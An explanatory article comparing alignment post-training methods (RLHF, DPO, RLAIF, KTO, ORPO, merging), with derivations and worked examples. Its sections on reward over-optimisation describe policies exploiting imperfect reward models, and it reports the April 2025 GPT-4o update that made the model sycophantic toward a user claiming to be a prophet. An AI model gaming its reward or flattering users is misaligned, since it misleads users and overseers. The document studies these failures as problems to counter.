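# RLAIF, ORPO, KTO and model merging compared with RLHF and DPO

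## What alignment post-training does, and which part each method changes

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large amount of text, mostly from the web, to predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and behaves roughly as its developers intend. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became the best-known post-training method when OpenAI named it as the method behind ChatGPT. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler rival, appeared in May 2023. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) and model merging each replace a different part of the process, so they are not entirely direct competitors to RLHF and DPO, although researchers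 often present them as alternatives.

### From continuing text to answering

A pretrained model, or base model, continues whatever text it receives. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because that extends the pattern, while a fine-tuned model answers that the capital is Paris. In another of the book's examples, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly named George W. Bush, but went on to mention the governor of Florida, an international convention on plant varieties, and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

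The first step towards that second behaviour is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses and continue training the model with the same next-token objective. They usually apply the objective only to the response tokens, so the model learns to write answers rather than users' questions. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, used roughly 10,000 such examples, mostly written by people. Lambert now estimates that a good set has around a million prompts, and on most tasks large synthetic datasets work best.

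*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, describes several limitations of using SFT alone. Good demonstrations are expensive to write. A model trained on a fixed set of them won't keep up with changes in what users want unless it is retrained. For qualities such as tone, harmlessness or creativity, there is no single correct response to copy, although most people can say which of two responses they prefer. SFT data also contains only examples to imitate and none to avoid. Preference training adds this negative signal and compares whole responses, whereas SFT trains on them token by token.

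Preference training changes how likely a model is to give a particular response to a prompt. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a response has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, its probability is 0.1. For a paragraph, this product is extremely small, so practitioners add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The resulting log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the response. A language model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a distribution a policy, and "the policy" has become the usual name for the model being trained.

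### Pairs, labels and scores

Most preference training starts from preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label marking which is better. Liu and colleagues give a real example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the responses of many models. A user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, replied "Jacob Zuma", which was out of date. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's response, so it is the chosen response and the other is the rejected response. As Lambert points out, the label records only which response is better, and both may be correct or both wrong.

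A binary label marks a single response as desirable or undesirable. Users produce such labels when they click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *KTO* that binary labels are more abundant than pairs, and cheaper and faster to collect. But they carry less information, since a thumbs-down does not show what a better answer would have looked like.

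Developers can turn pairs into binary labels by splitting them, so *n* pairs become 2*n* single examples, half desirable and half undesirable. This assumes that every rejected response is undesirable, which Ethayarajh and colleagues call naive, because a rejected response may have been good and merely lost to a better one. Binary labels can rarely be turned into pairs, since a thumbs-up on one prompt and a thumbs-down on another do not make a pair. Ratings, for instance from one to five, can be converted to either format. A threshold turns them into binary labels, and two differently rated responses to the same prompt make a pair.

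RLHF uses a reward model to score responses that nobody has labelled. This is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers train it on preference pairs until the chosen response tends to score higher than the rejected one. Only the differences between scores matter because, as Liu and colleagues note, adding the same amount to every score would fit the labels equally well. The trained reward model then scores the policy's responses, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards responses that score higher.

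### The reference model, and where responses come from

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. If training optimises the policy hard enough against it, the policy produces poor responses that score well. Lambert lists symptoms such as repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical working that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly wrong answer. The usual protection is to penalise the policy during training for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model that developers normally take after SFT.

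KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. To estimate it, one samples responses from the policy and averages the differences between the log-probabilities that the two models give them. The penalty is zero when the two distributions are identical and becomes large when the policy favours responses that are very unlikely under the reference model. A setting called beta controls how strongly training holds the policy to the reference model. DPO drops the separate reward model but keeps the reference model and beta in its loss function.

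The methods also differ in whose responses they learn from. The last stage of RLHF is on-policy, meaning that the current policy generates the responses, the reward model scores them, and the policy changes before it generates the next batch. Standard DPO is offline, meaning that it trains on a fixed dataset, whose responses may all have come from other models. This matters because a comparison between two responses that the policy would hardly ever generate may teach it little about the ones it does generate. Lambert notes that in discussions of preference data, "on-policy" often means only that the responses came from a recent version of the same model, such as its SFT checkpoint. DPO on a fixed set of such responses is still offline in the strict sense.

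### What each method changes

RLAIF replaces RLHF's human labelers with a language model, the AI labeler, which compares or scores responses. The later steps, including the reward model and the reinforcement learning, can stay the same. The term comes from Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, in which the labeler picks the better of two responses using a written principle in its prompt. A main attraction is price, since an AI label costs less than a cent and a human label costs a dollar or more.

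KTO changes the form of the label and therefore the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The KTO loss takes one response at a time with a binary label. KTO keeps the reference model and normally the SFT stage, although Ethayarajh and colleagues found that Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters did about as well without SFT.

ORPO (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) removes the separate preference-tuning stage and the frozen reference copy of the model. It adds a term to the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response that mildly penalises the rejected one. A pretrained model therefore learns to answer, and learns which of two answers is better, in a single run. ORPO still needs preference pairs, so it does not reduce labelling.

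Model merging combines the weights of two or more trained models into one, usually by averaging them. It takes place after this training sequence has ended and uses no prompts, labels or loss. The survey *Large Language Models Post-training* (Tie, 2025) classifies RLHF, RLAIF and DPO as alignment but puts merging under "integration and adaptation", alongside techniques for adding images or specialist knowledge. Lambert likewise describes merging as a way to combine specialist models that were trained separately, and gives Cohere's Command A as an example.

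| Method | Source of labels | Form of data | Models needed | Stage of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People | Preference pairs for the reward model, then prompts alone | Policy, reference model, reward model | After SFT |
| DPO | People or an AI labeler | Preference pairs | Policy, reference model | After SFT |
| RLAIF | AI labeler | Preference pairs or direct scores | As for RLHF, plus the AI labeler; direct scores can replace the reward model | After SFT |
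| KTO | People or an AI labeler | Binary labels on single responses | Policy, reference model | After SFT; some larger models can skip SFT |
| ORPO | People or an AI labeler | Preference pairs | Policy only | In place of SFT, on the pretrained model |
| Merging | None | None; it works on weights | Two or more trained models | After training |

### Why "RLAIF or DPO?" is badly posed

RLAIF changes where preference labels come from, while DPO changes how a model is trained on them. A developer can have an AI label preference pairs and then run DPO on them, which is strictly speaking AI feedback without reinforcement learning. This is common practice, and according to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods are AI-labelled. The first prominent one was UltraFeedback, for which a strong model rated the outputs of other models.

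The papers that introduced ORPO and KTO had already combined their new losses with AI feedback. Hong and colleagues trained their main ORPO models on UltraFeedback, so ORPO's headline results rest on AI labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues used the same dataset for some of their KTO experiments, splitting its AI-labeled preference pairs into binary labels. Offline training is also a separate choice from the loss. A variant called online DPO samples fresh responses from the current policy and collects new preferences on them during training. Any of the resulting models can later be merged, as long as their weights are compatible.

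Within a single training run, a developer has to pick one main way of learning from the feedback: reinforcement learning against a reward, or the DPO, KTO or ORPO loss. It makes sense to compare these options directly, but doing so is difficult because a published score for "ORPO" or "RLAIF" depends on the whole combination of base model, prompts, labeler, loss and order of stages. Hong and colleagues, for instance, compared an ORPO model with Zephyr, a DPO model with the same base model and the same source of preference data. But Zephyr had also gone through a separate round of SFT on chat conversations from a second dataset, UltraChat, so the gap between the two scores reflects that extra data as well as the change of loss.

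### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the methods differ. One prompt has a better and a worse answer, each 20 tokens long. The table gives each answer's log-probability (natural log) under the reference model and under the policy after some training.

| | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −40 | −38 |
| Policy after some training | −36 | −42 |
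| Change | +4 | −4 |

Before training, the worse answer's log-probability is 2 higher than the better one's, which makes it about 7 times as likely. After training, the better answer's log-probability is 6 higher, which makes it about 400 times as likely. Training has raised the better answer's log-probability by 4 and lowered the worse one's by 4, so each probability has changed by a factor of about 55. The change per token is much smaller. In the better answer, the typical probability of a token rises from about 13.5% to 16.5%, and this increase compounds over 20 tokens. Both answers are still very unlikely in absolute terms. The better one now has a probability of about 2 in 10 quadrillion, which is normal for an exact sequence of 20 tokens at these odds.

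The changes in the bottom row are the two answers' implicit rewards before DPO multiplies them by beta. DPO compares the +4 with the −4. KTO compares each change separately with a shared baseline. ORPO does not use the reference model's row. It uses the policy's average log-probability per token, which is −1.8 for the better answer and −2.1 for the worse.

In RLHF, a separate reward model supplies the reward, and the +4 counts as a penalty because it shows how far the policy has drifted on this answer. The +4 is the difference for a single answer, whereas the KL divergence averages such differences over many responses sampled from the policy. RLAIF keeps the same arithmetic but has an AI labeler decide which answer goes in the "better" column. If the labeler had swapped the two answers, the same procedure would have pushed the policy further towards the worse one. Merging uses none of these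 numbers, though one could compute a new row for the merged model afterwards to see the effect of the averaging.

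## How RLHF and DPO work

RLHF and DPO have the same objective, which is to train a policy that earns a high reward without moving far from the reference model. RLHF first trains a reward model on preference pairs, then uses reinforcement learning to optimize the policy against it. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, showed that a single loss on the same pairs has the same solution. This equivalence assumes unlimited data and models flexible enough to represent the ideal policy. Real training runs don't meet these conditions, so the two methods give different results.

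### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF starts from the SFT model. Once developers have preference pairs, they need a rule that connects the labels to scores. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a labeler preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

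P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance.

Real preferences don't always fit the Bradley-Terry model. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different quality decides each comparison, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Labelers also differ from one another, while the model assumes a single score for everyone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists both problems as known violations of Bradley-Terry. DPO makes the same assumption as RLHF, so switching to it doesn't avoid them.

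To train the reward model, developers minimise this loss over the preference pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

A reward model that scores both responses equally has a loss of 0.693, the natural log of 2. If it scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss drops to 0.127. If it scores the chosen response 2 points lower, the loss rises to 2.127, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Liu and colleagues point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, training the reward model is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Developers usually train on the preference data only once, to avoid overfitting.

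### Raising the reward with PPO

In the reinforcement-learning stage the policy writes a response y to each prompt, and training maximises the average of

r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where π(y) is the policy's probability for the response and π_ref(y) is the reference model's. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log term is the KL divergence, so the objective is reward minus beta times KL. In the running example, with beta at 0.1, the better answer's rise of 4 in log-probability takes 0.4 off whatever score the reward model gives it, and the worse answer's fall of 4 adds 0.4.

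Most of the early RLHF systems optimised this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017. PPO uses four models:

- The policy writes the responses, and training changes its weights.
- The reward model gives each finished response a single score. It stays frozen.
- The reference model, also frozen in the standard version, supplies its own log-probability for every token, from which PPO computes the KL penalty.
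- The value model predicts, at each token, how much reward the response will still bring after penalties. It starts as another copy of a language model and trains alongside the policy.

PPO uses a value model because one score for a whole response gives little information about which tokens raised or lowered it. PPO compares the reward that followed a token with the value model's prediction, and the difference is the token's advantage. The update makes the token more likely in that context if the advantage is positive, meaning the reward was higher than predicted, and less likely if it is negative.

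PPO also limits how much the policy changes on each batch of responses. It typically takes one to four update steps on a batch before the policy writes new responses, and a token stops contributing to these updates once its probability has moved far enough in the desired direction. With a 20% limit, a token being raised from its original probability of 0.10 stops contributing at 0.12. This clipping applies within a single batch, whereas the KL penalty limits the policy's total distance from the reference model.

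PPO is slow because it generates responses during training, and it is easy to run badly. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained a 34-billion-parameter code model on APPS, a set of programming problems. Before PPO, the model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. A baseline PPO run with batches of 64 cut that to 18.0%. With rescaled advantages, much larger batches and a reference model that slowly followed the policy, PPO raised it to 44.4%. A weak PPO result in a published comparison may therefore reflect the implementation rather than the algorithm.

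DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in its DeepSeekMath work and later used it to train the reasoning model R1. GRPO removes the value model, which saves a lot of memory. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, whereas PPO assigns credit token by token. When a program can check the answers, developers don't need a reward model either, and Lambert notes that many reasoning recipes also switch off the KL penalty.

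An answer's advantage depends on the other answers in its group. If two of the four answers are correct, the advantages become +1 and −1, so the gap between a right and a wrong answer shrinks from 2.31 to 2, although neither answer has changed. Gaikwad (2025) uses this dependence in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* to prove that GRPO cannot be rewritten as DPO's loss on pairs.

### Over-optimising the reward model

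When a policy exploits an imperfect reward model, researchers call this over-optimisation. Typically, the reward model's score keeps rising while response quality, as measured by people or separate tests, peaks and then declines. Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the task it trained on. An over-optimised policy may score highly on new prompts too, because it has learned to raise the reward model's score rather than to write better responses.

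Bai and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated the effect in 2022 by splitting a preference dataset in half and training a reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against one reward model and used the other only to check the results. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. The check was lenient because both reward models learned from the same kind of labels, so any bias they shared would have gone unnoticed.

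If labelers share a bias towards long, confident or agreeable answers, the reward model learns this preference and the policy then exaggerates it. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so sycophantic that it praised a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet". Lambert cites this as an example of misalignment and writes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to being supportive relative to being accurate.

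A stronger KL penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance from the reference model, though training may take more steps to reach that distance. Averaging several reward models is another common defence. Lambert considers the problem unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned approximation. Researchers have also found over-optimisation in DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit but learns from the same imperfect labels.

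### Deriving DPO

DPO's derivation starts from the RLHF objective. Take one prompt and suppose for now that the reward r is known. The task is to find the policy that maximises the average, over its own responses, of r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ). Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the average of

log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β = log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) ] )

The expression in square brackets is the reference model's probability for the response, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Over all responses, these products don't add up to 1, so they aren't yet a probability distribution. Dividing each by their total fixes that. The total is called the partition function:

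Z = sum over all responses y of π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)

Z depends on the prompt and the reward but not on the policy, so bringing it in changes the objective only by a constant. The rest of the objective is now the KL divergence between the policy and the rescaled distribution. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore the rescaled distribution itself:

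π(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

In the running example, suppose the reward model scores the better answer 0.8 and the worse one 0. With beta at 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by e^8, or about 3,000. The reference model made the worse answer about 7 times as likely, so the better one ends up about 400 times as likely, which matches the trained policy in the example. With beta at 0.5, the same rewards would multiply the odds by only about 5.

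Training should stop there because, after the KL adjustment, the better answer is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and the worse one is worth 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, so the policy gains nothing by moving more probability from one to the other.

Nobody can use the formula directly, because Z is a sum over every possible sequence of tokens. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around and solved for the reward instead:

r(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

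Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z, so it cancels, and the quantity that nobody could compute disappears. Putting the remaining terms into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − β log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) )

The DPO loss is still a loss for training a reward model, but the policy takes the reward model's place. The score for a response is the policy's implicit reward multiplied by beta. A developer needs only the log-probabilities of two fixed responses under the policy and the reference model, and can compute the reference model's once and store them. Training is then much like SFT, with no sampling and no value model.

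### The loss on the running example

Before training, the policy is identical to the reference model. Both implicit rewards are zero, so the margin is zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. After training, the implicit rewards are +4 for the better answer and −4 for the worse one. Beta scales them to +0.4 and −0.4, which makes the margin 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is about 0.69, the loss falls to about 0.371.

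The pair also has less influence on training than before. DPO weights each pair by the probability that the policy's current implicit rewards assign to the wrong ordering. That weight was 0.5 at the start and is now 0.31. It would be 0.69 if the policy had ranked the two answers the wrong way round by the same margin. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs that the policy still gets wrong.

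Beta sets how far the policy must move from the reference model to reach a given margin. At a beta of 0.1, a margin of 0.8 requires the two log-probability changes to differ by 8. At 0.5, a difference of 1.6 is enough, so the policy can fit the preference labels while staying much closer to the reference model.

Under Bradley-Terry, a margin of 0.8 means that 69 labelers in 100 would choose the better answer. If the dataset contained 100 votes on this pair, split 69 to 31, the loss would be lowest at that margin. But a preference dataset often has just one vote per pair. With one vote, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so nothing in that pair's data stops training from pushing the margin past 0.8. PPO applies its KL penalty to the responses that the policy writes throughout training. Raheja and Pochhi explain that DPO guarantees the KL constraint only at the ideal solution, and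 that it overfits more easily for this reason.

### What DPO gives up and how it fails

Standard DPO's main disadvantage compared with PPO is that it doesn't train on fresh samples from the policy. If the policy develops a flaw during PPO, the flaw appears in its next batch of responses, and the reward model can give those responses low scores. DPO can correct a flaw only if its fixed dataset happens to contain something similar.

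DPO also doesn't produce a separate reward model, which developers could reuse to pick the best of several candidate answers or to label data for a later training round. DPO's implicit reward can in principle score new responses too, but computing it requires both the policy and the reference model.

Another weakness is that the loss depends only on the margin. Suppose training had lowered the better answer's log-probability from −40 to −42 and the worse answer's from −38 to −48. The changes are −2 and −10, which still differ by 8. The margin is again 0.8 and the loss again 0.371, but the better answer is now about one-seventh as likely as before training. The probability that both answers lost must have gone to other responses, which no labeler has compared with either.

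This happened in a DPO run on a small Olmo model that Lambert describes in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training. The margin widened while the log-probability of the chosen responses gradually fell. Researchers call this likelihood displacement or preference displacement. It is unclear how much harm it does, but Lambert regards it as one possible reason online methods can outperform DPO. A common remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the policy for keeping the chosen response likely.

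Xu and colleagues constructed an extreme case with three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. A policy that produces the first response 10% of the time, the second never and the third 90% of the time minimises the DPO loss. PPO could not learn this policy, because its KL penalty for producing the third response would be infinite. Real language models give every response at least some probability, so the penalty would be finite in practice. But Xu and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem in a small simulation, where DPO raised the probability of a response missing from the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23.

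### PPO against DPO in 2024

By early 2024 DPO models were doing very well on academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO-style methods. Xu and colleagues set out to explain the discrepancy. For dialogue, they trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 human comparisons. GPT-4 judged the PPO model's response better in 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 30%, and called the rest ties. PPO's lead narrowed against iterative DPO, in which the policy generates new responses, a reward model labels them and DPO runs again. GPT-4 then preferred the PPO model in 36% of comparisons and the iterative DPO model in 28%.

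Xu and colleagues' safety experiment shows how much DPO depends on the model it starts from. The initial model, trained on general instructions, gave safe responses 41.6% of the time. PPO raised this to 99.5%, but DPO raised it only to 55.4%. When they first fine-tuned the model on safe responses from the preference dataset, so that it already wrote text like the data, DPO reached 71.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO brought it to 99.9%, level with PPO. However, the resulting responses were much less helpful than PPO's, scoring −2.96 against +1.69 on a scale where zero is the score of an existing safety-trained model.

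The widest gap was in competitive programming. On the CodeContest problems, Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. It solved 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after standard DPO, which left it writing meaningless code. But PPO's reward came from running each program against test cases, so the experiment doesn't show that a learned reward model would have done as well. The DPO pairs came from programs already in the dataset. PPO didn't help everywhere, since the 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.0% on the introductory APPS problems before PPO and 29.4% after it.

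Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a more closely matched comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started every run from Tülu 2 13B, an openly released SFT model, and used the same preference pairs for both methods. DPO trained directly on the pairs, while PPO used a reward model trained on them. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs and tested each model on 11 benchmarks. The table shows the average scores, compared with 56.8 for the starting model.

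| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. The choice of data mattered far more, since DPO's score varied by 6.3 points between the worst and best of these datasets.

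On average, PPO led DPO by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. The safety lead comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where the safety score fell from 91.8 before training to 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other. The coding lead is more dependable because PPO led on all five datasets. Ivison and colleagues also noticed that, when given no examples to follow, PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on maths problems, which may explain some of the gain in reasoning.

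Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the overall average surprisingly little, from 62.2 to 62.8, though accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 53% to 58%.

### On-policy and offline training since 2025

The 2024 experiments showed a gap but couldn't fully explain it, because PPO differs from DPO both in using a separate reward model and in training on fresh samples. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) separate the effects of these two differences, mainly by mathematical proof. They first assume unlimited data and examine what happens when the reward model or the policy is too limited to represent the ideal.

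| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the ideal policy | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy cannot | RLHF does at least as well | No fixed order |

A limited reward model hurts RLHF because it passes its errors on to the policy, while DPO fits the policy to the labels directly. If the policy model is limited instead, RLHF can still learn the correct reward and then find the best policy the model can represent. DPO fits the preference labels, and the policy that fits them best isn't always the one with the highest reward. Online DPO doesn't reliably close this gap, so fresh samples can't fully replace a good reward model. But when the reward and policy models have matching limitations, RLHF and standard DPO tie, and fresh samples can help online DPO beat both.

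Real systems fall in different parts of this table. InstructGPT trained a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, so its reward model was plausibly limited. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter policy with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which is closer to the opposite case.

Shi and colleagues find that RLHF has a further advantage when data is limited. In a task they constructed, the true reward depends on only k of a response's d features. With n labelled pairs, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, whereas a reward model that exploits the sparsity can reach roughly k log(d)/n. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, that is 1,000/n against about 69/n, ignoring constant factors. The task is artificial, but human preferences may well have this structure if a few qualities decide most comparisons.

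The main argument for fresh samples is that they reduce how much the dataset must cover. Raheja and Pochhi describe a 2024 theorem by Song and colleagues showing that an offline method such as DPO is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the dataset covers the responses of every policy that training might reach. Online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the best policy's responses. If a good response is missing from a fixed dataset, DPO gets no signal about it, while an online policy may produce it and receive a score. The benefit depends on the reward model scoring unfamiliar text accurately.

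On-policy training also seems to preserve more of what a model could already do, although the evidence that Lambert cites compares reinforcement learning with SFT, not with DPO. Chu and colleagues (2025) trained models to navigate city streets using compass directions and then tested them with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised per-step accuracy on the new version from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT cut it to 1.3%. Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on several tasks in turn and found that reinforcement learning forgot much less of the earlier ones. They argue that SFT pulls the policy towards every response in the dataset, including ones it would hardly ever write, and so takes probability from older skills, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts responses that the policy already produces. DPO also relies on a fixed dataset, but unlike SFT it has a reference model and negative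 examples, so these results may only partly apply to it.

Researchers have not settled how much the source of the responses matters for DPO. The Tülu 3 paper reported in late 2024 that preference pairs worked better when some of the responses came from the model in training. Geng and colleagues (2025) argue that the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses matters more than which models wrote them. Two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, follow this approach by taking chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B, so neither response comes from the model being trained.

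## Replacing human labels with AI labels (RLAIF)

Most of the mathematics of RLHF and DPO stays the same when an AI labeler replaces human labelers. The main difference is that a person usually picks one answer from each pair, while a language model gives a probability for each answer, and the reward model can train directly on those probabilities.

### From a prompt to a soft label

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study that first appeared in 2023, labelled pairs of summaries of Reddit posts as follows:

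1. They gave the labeler a description of the task, the post and the two summaries, and asked it to explain which summary was better.
2. They added this explanation to the prompt, followed by "Preferred Summary=", and read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. They rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1.
3. They swapped the order of the summaries and repeated both steps.
4. They averaged the two probabilities for each summary. The average is called a soft label.
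5. They trained a reward model on the soft labels and then ran reinforcement learning against it, as in RLHF.

If the labeler gives answer A a probability of 0.80 when A comes first and 0.50 when A comes second, the soft label for A is the average, 0.65. The labeler seems to favor whichever answer comes first, and averaging removes much of that bias. If it gave 0.90 to the first answer both times, A would get 0.90 and then 0.10. The average would be 0.50, so the label would carry no information about which answer is better.

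With a soft label p for answer A, the reward-model loss becomes

loss = −p log σ( r(A) − r(B) ) − (1 − p) log σ( r(B) − r(A) )

For p = 0.65, the loss is lowest when A scores 0.62 higher than B, because σ(0.62) is about 0.65. With a hard label, which rounds 0.65 up to 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, as it does with a single human vote.

The prompt affects how often AI labels agree with human labels, though not always in the expected direction. On summaries, detailed instructions and a request for reasoning raised agreement from 76.1% to 78.0%. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions, without the reasoning, cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. For harmlessness, two worked examples raised agreement from 69.4% to 72.1%. A developer can't predict these effects, so even an AI-labelled project needs some human labels to test its prompts.

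Lee and colleagues tested the AI labeler only on summary pairs where the human annotator had a strong preference, and those are probably easier to judge. This probably helped the labeler reach 78% agreement with the annotators, slightly above the 73% to 77% rate at which people agreed with one another.

### Constitutional AI

RLAIF began as one of two stages in a method for making an assistant less harmful without human labels for harm. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Constitutional AI*. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and used them in both stages.

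The self-revision stage starts with a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF only to be helpful. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then prompt the model to identify what is harmful about its reply, and it generates a critique saying that hacking is an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal. They then prompt it to rewrite the reply, and the new version advises against hacking the wifi. The researchers repeated this critique and revision four times per prompt, drawing a principle at random each time, and then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions. They used 182,831 harmful prompts, about three-quarters of them written by a language model. They also mixed in answers to ordinary requests to keep the model helpful.

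The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when they rewrote the reply without a critique. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because critiques may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

In the AI-preference stage, the fine-tuned model generates two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate labeler then uses a randomly chosen principle to assign each response a probability of being the better one. A single reward model was trained on 182,831 of these AI labels for harmlessness and 135,296 human labels for helpfulness, so the first RLAIF system still relied partly on human feedback.

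Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. But when the labeler reasoned first, it nearly always committed to one answer, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues limited these probabilities to between 0.40 and 0.60. A label of 0.97 trains the reward model toward a score gap of about 3.5, and limiting the label to 0.60 reduces that gap to 0.4. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

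Crowdworkers judged the resulting 52-billion-parameter model more harmless than models trained on human labels, and about as helpful. It also explained its refusals, while the earlier models were often evasive. But some of the gain may come from new instructions to the crowdworkers rather than from the AI labels. Bai and colleagues told them to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The human labels used to train the earlier models were collected without that instruction and probably rewarded evasion.

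The method also moves human influence from thousands of labels to a short list of rules, so it matters who writes them. Bai and colleagues described their own choice of rules as ad hoc and thought a wider group should revise them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes a variant, Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative group of people supplies the rules. The AI labeler then extends that group's judgement, rather than the designers', to new cases.

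### Scoring responses during training

The reward model in ordinary RLAIF learns from responses generated by the starting policy, so it becomes less reliable as training changes the policy. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem with direct RLAIF, or d-RLAIF, which has no reward model. During reinforcement learning, the AI labeler rates each new response from 1 to 10, and the rating becomes the reward.

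The rating is again an average weighted by probability. If the labeler gives a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the response scores 7.1. Rescaling from the range 1 to 10 to the range −1 to 1 turns this into a reward of about 0.36.

Direct RLAIF runs the labeler on every response throughout training, while ordinary RLAIF runs it only once over a fixed dataset. A very large labeler is therefore practical in ordinary RLAIF but takes a lot of compute in direct RLAIF, where Lee and colleagues used their smallest model.

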